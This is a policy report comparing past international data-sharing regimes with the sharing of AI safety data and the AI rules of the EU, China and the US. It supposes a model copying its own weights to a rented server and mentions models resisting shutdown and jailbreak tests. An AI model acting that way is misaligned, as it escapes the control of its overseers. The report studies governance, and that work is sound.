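No country can forecast its weather far ahead from its own readings alone, because weather systems cross borders. National weather services began cooperating through an international body in 1873. Its successor, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), set up the World Weather Watch in the 1960s, with main centres in Washington, Moscow and Melbourne. The United States and the Soviet Union exchanged temperature, pressure and wind speed readings throughout the Cold War, while their armed forces kept specialised forecasts and satellite images to themselves.

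Weather readings have military value in wartime. During the Second World War, governments kept them secret because bomber crews and invasion planners depended on them. In peacetime, a country loses little by sharing its readings and gets better forecasts in return. Lying would also be hard to get away with, because a false pressure reading would not match those from neighbouring stations and satellites.

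Commercial pressure came closer than the Cold War to ending the exchange of weather data. Zillman (2019) recounts in *Origin, Impact and Aftermath of WMO Resolution 40* that, from the mid-1980s, several governments pushed their weather services to operate more like businesses. Services that had cooperated for a century became competitors, and some restricted their data, presumably to stop foreign services from using it to win their customers. The crisis came to a head in 1995, the year Zillman became WMO's president.

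At the World Meteorological Organization's 1995 congress, a group of delegates worked late into the night for weeks on a compromise. When Zou Jingmeng of China, the congress's president, put it to the full meeting, nobody objected.

The compromise, Resolution 40, divided the data into two categories. Members must exchange "essential" data free and without conditions. WMO's *Annex I to Resolution 40 (Cg-XII)* sets the minimum at atmospheric readings roughly every 200 kilometres and every six to 12 hours. Members should also share "additional" data, but they may restrict its commercial re-export. A weather service could therefore give away the coarse data that every forecaster needs and still earn money from more detailed data.

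Members spent much of the next decade working out what the wording meant. Zillman regrets that people who had lived through 1995 were too afraid of reopening the dispute to write free exchange into WMO's founding convention. The compromise has held anyway. In 2021 WMO approved a broader policy that also covers climate and water data. According to Digital Watch's *World Meteorological Organization*, the policy reaffirms free and unrestricted exchange among the 193 members. UN agencies also launched a fund that year to help poorer countries run weather stations, so that they don't bear the whole cost of readings that benefit everyone.

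### Nuclear tests

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The treaty did not take effect until 1990, largely because the two countries disagreed about how to check compliance.

A seismometer can detect a large underground explosion from thousands of kilometres away, but it is harder to work out the size of the bomb from the strength of the tremor. The hot rock deep beneath the American test site in Nevada absorbs more of the tremor than the cold, stable rock beneath Semipalatinsk, the Soviet site in Kazakhstan. If *Y* is the size of the explosion in kilotons and *m* is its seismic magnitude, seismologists have used formulas close to these:

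- Nevada: *m* = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ *Y*
- Semipalatinsk: *m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ *Y*

A test at the 150-kiloton limit at Semipalatinsk would have a magnitude of about 6.08. An American who applied the Nevada formula would have calculated about 470 kilotons, roughly three times the limit. In the 1980s, the US government accused the Soviet Union of probable violations, and many seismologists attributed the accusations to errors of this kind.

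In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other's scientists measure one of its nuclear tests, in Nevada in August and at Semipalatinsk in September. The scientists used seismometers and a cable in a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and they calculated the size of the explosion from how fast this happened. This let the visitors measure the explosion without seeing the bomb's design, and they could use the result to correct their formulas for estimating a test's size from seismic data.

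Equipment so close to a weapon might have picked up other secrets, so the rules the two governments agreed in 1990 let the host block signals unrelated to the size of the explosion. The host could also choose which of two identical sets of the visitors' equipment to use and examine the other. The ten identical boxes suggested for data centres would work in much the same way. Bucknall and colleagues credit the 1988 experiment with helping to advance arms control agreements.

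AI testers could calibrate their methods in a similar way without exposing secrets. American and Chinese institutes could run their own tests on the same published model, such as GLM-5.2, and compare the results. They would then know whether a "moderate" hacking risk in a Chinese report would count as high in an American one.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans nuclear explosions of any size. Negotiators in Geneva failed to reach the consensus their rules required, so the UN General Assembly adopted the treaty by a vote, according to *30 years later* (2026) by the anti-nuclear doctors' group IPPNW. The vote couldn't make the objectors join, and the treaty takes effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports that the United States, Russia and China are among those still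 refusing to ratify.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has not entered into force, but its monitoring network already operates. About 300 stations around the world record tremors, underwater sound, very low-pitched sound in the air and radioactive particles. A data centre in Vienna offers the raw readings and its own analysis to every country that has signed. Kenya can get the same readings as the United States, although the Americans also have spy satellites whose pictures they don't share. The centre leaves each government to decide whether an event was a nuclear test. Some countries also use the readings for tsunami warnings, which gives them a reason to keep the stations going even when nobody is testing bombs.

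By September 2026, 179 countries had ratified the treaty, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (A treaty untested by time, 2026). But the voluntary halt to testing that the largest nuclear powers have observed since the 1990s is now in doubt. Lederer reports that the United States and Russia threatened in late 2025 to resume testing, and that President Trump accused Russia and China of already testing, which Russia and China deny. IPPNW maintains that every signatory is complying.

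The network can't settle the argument, because its designers built it to detect explosions of about one kiloton, and it might miss a much smaller one. Inspectors could examine a suspected site, but no country can demand an inspection until the treaty takes effect. Until then they can only practise, as about 250 experts from more than 60 countries did in Namibia in November, Kommersant reported.

Another arrangement from the same period, the Open Skies Treaty, has lost its two most important members. From 2002, members could fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory with sensors limited to an agreed resolution, and the host country could inspect the aircraft first. The United States left in 2020, complaining that Russia restricted some flights, and Russia left the following year. American spy satellites already took sharper pictures than the treaty allowed, so the United States lost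 less by leaving than most of its allies would have.

### Flu viruses and genetic sequences

The main dispute over sharing flu viruses has been between rich and poor countries and has had little to do with military rivalry. Virus sharing is still the closest precedent for AI data, because much of the useful information in a virus can be copied.

For decades, laboratories sent samples of new flu viruses to a network run by the World Health Organization (WHO), which used them to track outbreaks and help develop vaccines. No treaty required this. In late 2006 Indonesia, which had more confirmed deaths from H5N1 bird flu than any other country, stopped sending its samples. *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy* (Fidler, 2008) reports that Indonesia apparently did this because an Australian company had developed a vaccine from a strain that Indonesia had given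 the WHO. The WHO also acknowledged that someone had sought patents on modified samples without the supplying countries' consent. Indonesia objected that poor countries supplied viruses for free and then couldn't afford the vaccines.

*Towards mutual trust, transparency and equity in virus sharing mechanism* (2008) sets out Indonesia's position, which rested on sovereignty over its biological materials, openness about how the network used them, and fairness between rich and poor countries. Its lead author, Endang Rahayu Sedyaningsih, became Indonesia's health minister the next year.

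The American delegation replied that international health rules obliged every country to share samples without preconditions. But those rules required countries to provide "public health information" and didn't specify whether that included a virus. Fidler also doubts Indonesia's claim to own the samples. Indonesia took the idea from a biodiversity treaty meant to protect resources that a country has looked after, whereas bird flu had spread into Indonesia and its government was trying to eradicate it.

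An AI incident channel could have the same ambiguity. A duty to share "information" about an accident might or might not cover the full transcript, and a government that wanted to withhold it would interpret the duty narrowly.

Indonesia withheld its H5N1 samples for most of 2007 and resumed some sharing that September, according to *Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic*. By October 2009 it was again refusing to share samples until governments agreed on a global system, the Taipei Times (2009) reported.

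WHO members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in 2011. Laboratories in the WHO's network exchange viruses under a standard contract that requires nothing in return. A company that wants the viruses signs a different contract and chooses which benefits to provide from a list. Health Policy Watch's *WHA Strengthens Benefit Sharing System For Pandemic Flu Vaccine Development* gives the examples of donating 10% of vaccine production or granting free licences to manufacturers in developing countries. WHO members later closed a loophole that could have let companies avoid this contract by having a non-profit laboratory do the work.

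The WHO counts more than 100 company contracts and $350 million in contributions in *15 years of PIP implementation*, and says the framework has secured about 11% of future pandemic vaccine production. The Brussels Times' *Open access or open extraction* is more critical, citing independent analyses that found the framework secured access to viruses but did not reliably deliver benefits to the countries that supplied them. The vaccine promises are also untested. There has been no flu pandemic since 2009, so nobody knows whether companies and their governments would let the doses leave the country in an emergency.

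Genetic sequences are harder to control than samples because once a laboratory has read a virus's genetic code, anyone can send it round the world as a text file. Governments couldn't agree in 2011 whether to include sequences in the framework, so a company that works only from a sequence has no obligations under it. According to Health Policy Watch, companies had already developed several products this way, though they still needed physical viruses for testing. Indonesia and Thailand wanted the same rules for sequences as for samples, which the United States opposed.

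GISAID, the database that the flu network mostly uses, requires users to identify themselves and accept an access agreement, as Health Policy Watch's *WHO Asked To Speed Up Exploration Of Including Flu Virus Information* explains. This makes it possible to see who has access to the sequences, but it is much harder to find out what those users did with them or who else received a copy.

A country that withholds virus samples can also suddenly lose its bargaining power if the virus spreads abroad. In 2016, Brazil's laws on biological materials delayed access to Zika samples. According to *Application of the Nagoya Protocol to veterinary pathogens*, there was nothing left to negotiate once the virus spread to Puerto Rico, where American government researchers could easily get it.

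WHO members adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 but postponed the hardest part, an annex on sharing pathogens and benefits. The agreement can't take effect without the annex, and in May 2026 members gave themselves another year to finish it.

*PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) compares the two main proposals. Under the African countries' "federated" model, the countries that supply samples and raw data would keep control of them, and users would access the data through national or regional institutions. The EU's "hybrid" model would connect existing laboratories and databases under common rules, with several kinds of access. Both would give each sample a permanent identifier linked to its genetic sequences, so that people could trace where the data came from and how it was shared.

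The proposals also differ on when companies should have to promise something in return for access. More than 80 countries supported draft contracts that would tie access to benefits from the start. China belongs to a group of 33 countries, including India and Brazil, that wants a stronger commitment to equity. The EU and other industrialised countries answered that strict terms in the earliest stages of research could slow the work and encourage people to avoid the system.

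*Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that in early November negotiators still had no consensus on the Pandemic Agreement's annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS). Pakistan's delegate told them that countries would share quickly "when they can see what comes back". On 13 November, WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) repeated the aim of finishing by May 2027. The United States left the WHO in January 2026 and will probably stay outside any agreement the others reach.

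### Computer security certificates

Governments that buy firewalls or smart cards want evidence that these products are secure, and manufacturers don't want to repeat tests in every country. The Common Criteria are an international standard for these tests. The United States can accept a certificate from Germany or Japan under a recognition arrangement that began in 1998 and now includes about 30 countries.

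The arrangement covers only the less demanding of the standard's seven levels of assurance. At level 2, testers check the product's basic design and try it out, while from level 4 upwards they also examine source code. Members used to recognise certificates up to level 4. Since 2014 they have generally stopped at level 2, partly because laboratories' results at the higher levels were hard to compare. The exceptions are some types of product for which members have written detailed requirements together. European countries also recognise certificates at higher levels among themselves. Governments therefore accept foreign certificates for ordinary products, but they often want their own experts or those of close allies to examine the equipment that protects their secrets.

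The arrangement has lasted because it saves manufacturers time and money, and because members periodically check one another's certification bodies. China has not joined, although its national standard is practically a translation of the Common Criteria. Using the same tests has evidently not been enough for the United States and China to accept each other's results.

### China's Wi-Fi standard

In 2003 China announced that all Wi-Fi equipment sold in the country would have to use a Chinese security standard, WAPI. China had a good technical reason to want a new standard, because researchers had broken the original Wi-Fi encryption. But the Chinese government disclosed WAPI's cipher only to selected Chinese companies. Foreign manufacturers would have had to work with these companies, some of them competitors, and show them technical details of their products. Outside experts couldn't check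 the cipher for weaknesses or a backdoor.

Intel refused to comply, and three members of the American cabinet wrote to Beijing to object. In April 2004, about six weeks before the deadline, China postponed the requirement indefinitely. It then proposed WAPI as an international standard and published the cipher in January 2006. That March, national standards bodies rejected WAPI and approved its American-backed rival, 802.11i, better known as WPA2. China complained that the process had been unfair.

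Secrecy was probably not the only reason for the defeat. Foreign companies had already invested in 802.11i and would have had commercial reasons to oppose WAPI even if it had been completely open. Chinese regulators later pressed phone makers to support WAPI alongside ordinary Wi-Fi. Many phones sold in China now support both, but ordinary Wi-Fi dominates there too. The cipher has been more successful than the standard. It gained acceptance under the name SM4 once experts around the world could study it, and it became part of an international encryption standard in 2021.

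### Satellite navigation

GPS belongs to the US military, which until 2000 deliberately made it less accurate for civilians. The EU planned its own system, Galileo, partly to avoid depending on GPS. The US objected because one of Galileo's encrypted signals would overlap with a new GPS military signal. In a war, American forces could not have jammed the European signal without also jamming their own.

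The United States and the EU settled the dispute in 2004. The EU changed its encrypted signal, and both agreed to broadcast a common civil signal so that a cheap receiver could use both systems. They publish the specifications of their civil signals and keep the codes for the military and government ones secret. Each side's users also benefit from the other's satellites. A receiver normally needs signals from at least four satellites to work out its position and the time, and a phone in a narrow street might pick up only three from GPS but several more from Galileo.

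China joined the EU's satellite navigation system, Galileo, as an investor in 2003, but the EU kept it away from the most sensitive parts. China concentrated on its own system, BeiDou, which has covered the whole world since 2020. In 2017 the United States and China jointly confirmed that the civil signals of GPS and BeiDou were designed to work together. Americans can use BeiDou on their phones without trusting the Chinese government, because a phone can compare the BeiDou position with the GPS position. Phones around the world still combine these systems, even though relations between the powers that run them have worsened.

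### How the cases compare

| Case | Mutual need | Low military value | Cheap checking | Return for contributors | Position in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weather readings | Strong | Yes, in peacetime | Yes | Better forecasts | Working |
| Nuclear test readings | Strong | Yes for readings, no for weapons | Yes, except for very small tests | The whole network's data | Working, though the treaty is not in force |
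| Flu viruses | Strong but unequal | Mostly | Samples yes, sequences no | Some money and promised vaccines | Working for flu samples, stalled for other pathogens |
| Security certificates | Moderate | Yes at low levels | Fairly | Fewer repeated tests | Working, without China |
| WAPI | Weak | Disputed | Not while the cipher was secret | Mostly for Chinese companies | Failed as a requirement for all equipment |
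| Satellite navigation | Moderate | Yes for civil signals | Yes | More satellites for everyone | Working |

Weather readings meet all four conditions, and their exchange is also the oldest and most open. But it almost ended in 1995, when weather services began to see one another as commercial competitors. Sharing AI data could run into the same problem, because leading developers compete even when their governments are allies.

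Giving contributors too little in return has caused the most trouble in the sharing of flu viruses. Rich countries argued, correctly, that everyone gains when scientists can track a virus, but Indonesia also wanted vaccines. Poor countries that supply language data for AI could reasonably make a similar demand.

Military value seems to be less of an obstacle to sharing when governments can separate out the sensitive part. The nuclear powers shared the size of an explosion but kept the bomb's design secret. Members of the World Meteorological Organization share coarse readings freely and may restrict the commercial use of finer ones. Members of the Common Criteria arrangement mostly recognize each other's security certifications only up to level 2, and navigation systems have separate civil and military signals. In all four cases, negotiators found a dividing line that engineers could draw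 precisely. Much of the difficulty with AI is in finding an equally clear line.

### Which case each kind of AI safety data resembles

Incident reports have most in common with weather readings. Every country gains from an early warning about trouble that could reach it, and a warning without details of the attack does the sender little harm. But unlike a storm, which neighbouring countries would detect, an accident on a company's own computers can stay hidden, because no network of sensors would reveal the missing report. Reports that include details of the attack are more like flu samples, because the same material can help people build a defence or cause another outbreak.

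Evaluation results resemble security certificates. If governments follow the same pattern, they will accept foreign results for basic tests long before they accept them for tests of hacking or biological weapons capabilities. An AI certificate would also go out of date faster. A smart card may stay the same for years, but a developer can update its model every few weeks, and anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can retrain it. Laboratories would therefore have to tie each certificate to a cryptographic commitment to the weights.

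Secret evaluation questions raise some of the same suspicion as WAPI's secret cipher, since a rival has little reason to trust a test it can't inspect. China could answer criticism of its cipher by publishing it, because a good cipher stays secure when everyone knows how it works, but publishing the evaluation questions would ruin the test. Testers could instead publish their method and some sample questions and run the rest inside an enclave, though the rival would still have to believe that the hidden questions were fair.

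Training data is most like genetic sequences, which people can copy and use without telling the supplier. Negotiators hope permanent identifiers will help track pathogen data from the laboratory to the finished product. A developer could attach similar labels to its datasets, but the labels would be lost in training. A flu vaccine usually contains recognisable parts of a particular strain, so a laboratory can compare it with known sequences. A model, however, blends millions of documents into its weights, and tests for whether it was trained on a particular document work best soon after that training. If another company distils the model, its product may benefit from the document even if the company never had a copy.

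None of the six cases closely matches user logs, because weather readings and viruses don't contain people's private conversations. But the African proposal for pathogen data offers a workable model. The data would stay where it is, and outsiders would reach it through a local institution, much as researchers sent their code to Dailymotion's server. Developers also have more lasting control over their logs than Brazil had over Zika, because a virus can turn up in another country, while a company's logs usually exist only on computers it controls.

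For model weights, the best comparison is with nuclear tests, which rivals measured from outside without seeing the weapon's design. Remote testing and secure enclaves are meant to let outsiders test an AI model without seeing its weights. But a model is harder to measure than an explosion, whose size is a single number. A model has many abilities, and an unskilled tester may fail to draw out the most dangerous ones. A rival can also use the model's answers to train another model, whereas a seismometer reading doesn't show anyone how to build a bomb.

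Weights are also far easier to copy than weapons. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up about one terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a phone. Inspectors can count missiles and watch a crew destroy them, but if they watch a developer delete a file, they can't know whether someone has kept another copy.

Operators of navigation satellites broadcast civil signals openly and encrypt military ones. Some AI developers similarly publish their weaker models and keep their strongest ones closed. But the satellite operators designed the two signals separately, while a hospital and a hacker can run the same model weights. Nobody has yet found a reliable way to publish only the capabilities the hospital needs.

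## Whether national AI safety rules can be made to fit together

Countries could accept each other's security certificates because they had first agreed how to test a firewall. The European Union, China and the United States have no such agreement on AI, but each already requires or asks developers to give some information to its own authorities. If they asked for similar information, less secret material would have to cross borders. A developer could prepare one set of documents, run one set of tests at home and give each government results that its officials understand.

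Governments trying to make their AI safety rules fit together might share only terms, might also share test methods, or might even accept each other's test results. Much of the shared vocabulary already exists, and allies have begun to share methods. Accepting a rival's test results for frontier models still looks distant.

### What developers show the European Union

The EU has the widest powers on paper. *Article 53* of its AI Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to document how it trained and tested the model, give the documents to the authorities on request, and publish a summary of the training content. Developers who release a model and its weights under an open-source licence are exempt from the documentation requirements, unless the model poses "systemic risk", a label for the most capable models. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the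 AI Act* lists further duties for systemic-risk models, including risk assessment and incident reports.

The public summary of training content will probably help safety testers less than its name suggests. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes a six-page form that asks where the data came from, such as scraped websites, private datasets or the company's own users. The form is mainly meant to help people enforce copyright and privacy rights, and it has no section on dual-use subjects such as pathogens. By 12 January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz had found only five published summaries, none from a major developer. The Commission couldn't fine anyone for a missing summary until August, so more may have appeared since.

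In private, the Commission can demand much more. *Article 91* lets it request the documents and any other information it needs to check compliance. *Article 92* lets its AI Office test a model or appoint independent experts to do so. In July, the Commission set out the details in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). It can demand access to the weights, the source code, the computers that host the model and everything the developer's own employees can see.

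The Commission may also order a developer to switch off any logging that would record the test. This addresses the problem AVERI had at Google, which was how to test a model without showing its owner the questions. Officials would still have to check that the logging was off.

The AI Office has been able to use these powers since 2 August 2026. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission calls technical discussions with developers its "first tool of choice" and reserves formal demands, fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover and orders to withdraw a model for cases where these discussions fail. The office may also be short of staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the group Pour Demain, which found the office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose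 models by 2030.

*Article 78* obliges officials to protect trade secrets, request only the information that is strictly necessary and delete it when they no longer need it. Its fifth paragraph allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with a foreign regulator if the two have signed an arrangement that guarantees enough confidentiality. EU law therefore already permits the kind of sharing that allies want, and in principle permits it with China too.

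### What developers show Chinese regulators

China checks AI models earlier than the EU does. Domino Theory, a news site, describes 2023 rules that require providers of generative AI to submit their models to the Cyberspace Administration for content tests before public release. The rules cover services offered to the public in mainland China that could influence opinion, but not models that a company uses only internally or offers only abroad. During an inspection, a provider must explain the source, scale and type of its training data and how it labelled them. Inspectors must keep trade secrets confidential, much as in Europe.

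TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, set numerical thresholds for these duties in a technical document of February 2024, and a national standard in force since November 2025 largely keeps them. A company must have people read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items from its training data, and at least 96% must be acceptable. It must not use a source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful. It also needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the model's answers to a sample of them must be acceptable. The document limits refusals of legitimate questions to 5%, so that a model can't pass by refusing everything.

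A sample of 4,000 measures common problems well. If the true share of acceptable items is 96%, the sample will usually come within 0.6 percentage points of it. But a company could pass with 160 unacceptable items in the sample, equivalent to 40 million in a dataset of a billion documents. The method suits a government worried about the material's general tone. Like spot checks on training runs, it would probably miss a small amount of dangerous knowledge, and finding a little wouldn't make the dataset fail.

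### What developers show American authorities

The US federal government relies mostly on developers' voluntary cooperation. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute that later became CAISI access to major new models before and after release. Five months later, President Trump revoked his predecessor's order requiring developers to disclose safety test results. He partly changed course after the release of Mythos 5. According to Domino Theory, a June 2026 order created a voluntary process in which companies submit models for up to 30 days of government testing. Domino Theory also reports critics' objections that the method is secret, that the agencies involved have lost staff, and that the process covers only closed models, which leaves out China's open ones. In August, the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking ability, as Stanciuc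 (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*.

American developers' legal duties come mainly from the states. Under a California law in force since January 2026, the largest developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They must also send that office summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Chinese filing doesn't cover such models. A second California law requires developers to publish a short description of their training datasets, so one well-written document might satisfy both California and the EU. The Trump administration has tried to stop states from setting their own AI rules, but an executive order can't repeal a state law.

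| | European Union | China | United States |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training data | Public summary of sources, more on request | Sampled check of the content | Public description in California |
| Access to the model | Compulsory if the Commission demands it | Tests of the public service | Voluntary |
| Incident reports | Compulsory for the most capable models | Under general network-security rules | Compulsory in California for the largest developers |
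| Usual timing | After release | Before public release | Before release, if the company agrees |

### When two governments' demands conflict

These duties can also conflict, because they apply to foreign developers who sell in the market. For example, the AI Office could demand the weights of a Shanghai company's strongest closed model in order to examine it, but China's draft export controls and its data law might both forbid the company to send them. The company would then have to break European or Chinese law, or leave the European market.

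Remote testing would avoid most of this. The EU regulation requires only that access be appropriate to the purpose of the test, and the Chinese ministry doesn't count online queries as exports. The Commission could therefore query the model over the internet, though it couldn't check whether the developer was recording the queries.

American models pose a similar but less predictable problem. No standing rule stops Anthropic from complying with a European demand, but an order like the one in June, which barred all foreign nationals from two models, would also shut out the AI Office's testers.

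### A common vocabulary

The United States, China and many European countries take part in the joint AI committee of ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies. One of its standards, ISO/IEC 22989, defines basic terms. Another, ISO/IEC 42001, describes how an organisation should manage AI, and China has adopted it as a national standard.

Even so, ISO and the EU's AI Act define "risk" differently. ISO's general definition is the effect of uncertainty on objectives, in practice usually the organisation's own. The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. A chatbot that might embarrass its maker without hurting anyone is a risk under ISO's definition but hardly under the Act's. European standards writers have been drafting their own quality-management standard for the Act, partly because the international one doesn't focus enough on harm to people.

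European standards have been slow, too. The EU postponed its rules for "high-risk" systems, such as recruitment software, from August 2026 to December 2027, and its rules for high-risk systems built into regulated products to August 2028. The law firm Cooley says the main reason for the first delay was that the standards weren't ready. If countries that share a law and a market need this long, rivals will probably need longer to agree on anything beyond definitions.

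Translation is another difficulty because Chinese uses one word, 安全, for both safety and security. A Chinese "AI safety" standard may therefore cover hacking, censorship and accidents together. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University published a glossary in August 2024 that sets American and Chinese definitions side by side, and updated it in January 2026. Yaqi Li, a recent graduate, argues in *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (China Focus, 2026) that NIST and TC260 should appoint people to bring such work into official standards. This would cost little and disclose nothing, and it could prevent some arguments about what the incident channel covers.

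For incidents, the OECD published a common reporting format in February 2025 with 29 items, seven of them compulsory. It distinguishes an incident, in which harm has occurred, from a hazard, which could plausibly have led to harm. Laws draw the line in other places. Suppose a model copies its own weights to a rented server, and engineers delete the copy before anyone gets hurt:

| Rule | Must the developer report it? | Deadline |
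| --- | --- | --- |
| EU code of practice | Yes, as a serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| California law | Only if the model deceived its developer in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe | 15 days |
| Chinese rules on network incidents | Depends on the damage to networks or data | As little as 4 hours for an ordinary operator |
| OECD format | No, but it could record the event as a hazard | None |

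A shared form would let Brussels and Sacramento compare the reports they received. It wouldn't make California's emergency office receive this one.

Published comparisons can help companies work with more than one country's AI rules. In 2023, for example, NIST and Singapore matched the items in their voluntary AI frameworks against each other. This kind of comparison shows where both frameworks mention a topic such as robustness, but not whether a model that one country considers robust would satisfy the other.

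### The Carolina Principles

The United States and China agreed on the same text in September 2026, when G20 ministers met in North Carolina and endorsed *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026). The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026) reports that every member, including China and Russia, backed the principles, and that G20 leaders would consider them at their December summit.

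Under the principles, governments should prefer existing sector rules to new ones and weigh what is lost by delaying a technology. They should also support international standards that set a required result and let companies choose how to achieve it. Such standards would suit AI testing because Chinese and American developers build and train their models differently.

But the text is not binding, never mentions AI by name and creates no duty to share information about incidents or give anyone access to a model. It also tells members to "preserve national sovereignty" over technology policy. The Star describes it as a call to avoid new AI regulators, though the published text contains no such request. The EU was able to endorse it a month after starting to enforce the AI Act, and China was able to do so without dropping its filing system. Their signatures are therefore weak evidence that national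 AI rules are converging.

In a separate statement from the same meeting, the G20 (2026) ministers suggested using AI to compare countries' standards and test data for products in general, to reduce duplicate testing. An AI system could probably also draft a good comparison of the three AI rulebooks, but officials in each capital would want to check one written by a rival's model.

Other governments want firmer rules. Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) reports that later in September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and possibly an international oversight body. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), from November, also says that no single state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks.

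### Joint tests by the network of AI institutes

Allies have gone further with test methods. The UK AI Security Institute (2026) lists ten members of an international network of government AI institutes: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The network dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025 and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

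In the first joint test, in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes tested Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 for academic knowledge, hallucination and performance in several languages. They concluded that small differences in method could affect the results.

The second test, in early 2025, was larger. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants put 699 prompts to two open-weight models, the French Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2. The test used ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Kiswahili and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, other crime and jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Another AI model judged the answers, and people who knew the language then checked its judgments.

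Safeguards were usually a little weaker in languages other than English, but every language stayed within roughly 10 to 15% of the English result for both models. Protection against jailbreaks was the weakest. In some languages, including Mandarin and Kiswahili, a model might warn the user but still give part of the harmful instructions.

The testers learned at least as much about their methods. Literal translation worked badly, for example when it left English names in a prompt in another language. In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, the models tended to avoid blunt refusals, which speakers may consider impolite, so a judge looking for a clear "no" could miss a refusal. People sometimes changed their verdicts when they saw the same answer again. Vij and colleagues conclude that an AI judge is a promising start but still needs human supervision.

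Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages. Australia repeated the Mandarin tests and Japan repeated the Japanese tests, using the same settings on slightly different computing systems to see whether the system affected the results. Most of the reported figures come from a single run. Three of the five categories had only 100 prompts each, so a ten-point gap between two languages in one of those categories could easily be due to chance. The models also appear in the published results only as "A" and "B", so a ministry in Nairobi can't use the results to choose the safer model.

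A third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents. According to *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), Singapore led the tests for fraud and leaks of sensitive information, in nine languages, and Britain led those for hacking. As in the second exercise, the participants named in the report don't include the United States. The United States was still part of the network that December, when CAISI hosted a meeting of the network's members in San Diego.

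### Who designs the tests and who runs them

Taking part in an exercise doesn't always give a member influence over it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined the documented role of every member in the three exercises. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya labelled answers at first, and in the third exercise its researchers designed new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but the paper found no record that Kenya ran a model itself. By contrast, the EU's AI Office ran hacking tests that others had designed.

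Adan and colleagues distinguish between setting the rules of a test, such as what counts as harm and how to score it, and supplying tasks within those rules. Kenya supplied tasks. That work is useful and a country can learn from it, but it gives the country little protection if the leading institutes lose interest or choose measures that don't suit it.

China is unlikely to join on Kenya's terms. It has its own laboratories and would want to help write the scoring rules, and other members might then worry about sharing their best methods for testing models' hacking abilities. But Chinese institutes could compare some results without joining. Singapore has published the prompts from the second exercise, and anyone can download the two models, so a Chinese laboratory could repeat the Mandarin tests and publish its verdicts beside Australia's. Developers may have trained on the prompts by now,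 which would make them unreliable for testing new models, but repeating the tests would still show whether Chinese and Australian testers judge the same earlier answers alike.

### Same words, different tests

The two laboratories would probably agree more often about privacy than about politics. TC260's document lists 31 risks, and the first group concerns content that violates "core socialist values", such as incitement to subvert the state or damage to the country's image. A model that gave an accurate account of the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square would do badly on questions testing for these risks.

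The United States also tests political content, with the opposite aim. The American evaluation of DeepSeek that Commerce Secretary Lutnick praised reported that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives about four times as often as American models did. On such questions, an answer that passes one government's test could fail the other's. A common testing method would not help, because the two governments disagree about which answers are right.

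EU, Californian and Chinese rules treat loss of control differently. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) includes it among the large-scale risks that developers of the most capable models must address. California's law counts it as an incident only if it causes death or injury. In China, TC260's AI safety framework, revised in September 2025, also warns about it, but the sampling rules for training data and answers don't test for it. All three governments can say that they want AI to stay under human control, but the AI Office still wouldn't learn from a Chinese filing whether a model resists being switched off.

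This makes it hard for governments to choose where to begin. Tests of political content need few secrets, but governments disagree about what a good answer is. They agree much more about hacking and biological weapons, but those tests are among the most secret. Tests of privacy, fraud and intellectual property are a middle option. TC260's list covers privacy and intellectual property, as did the network's second exercise, and the tests reveal little that would help an attacker. They are less urgent than testing whether a model would help with a bioweapon, but rivals could use them to find out whether they can run a common test.

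### Accepting each other's results

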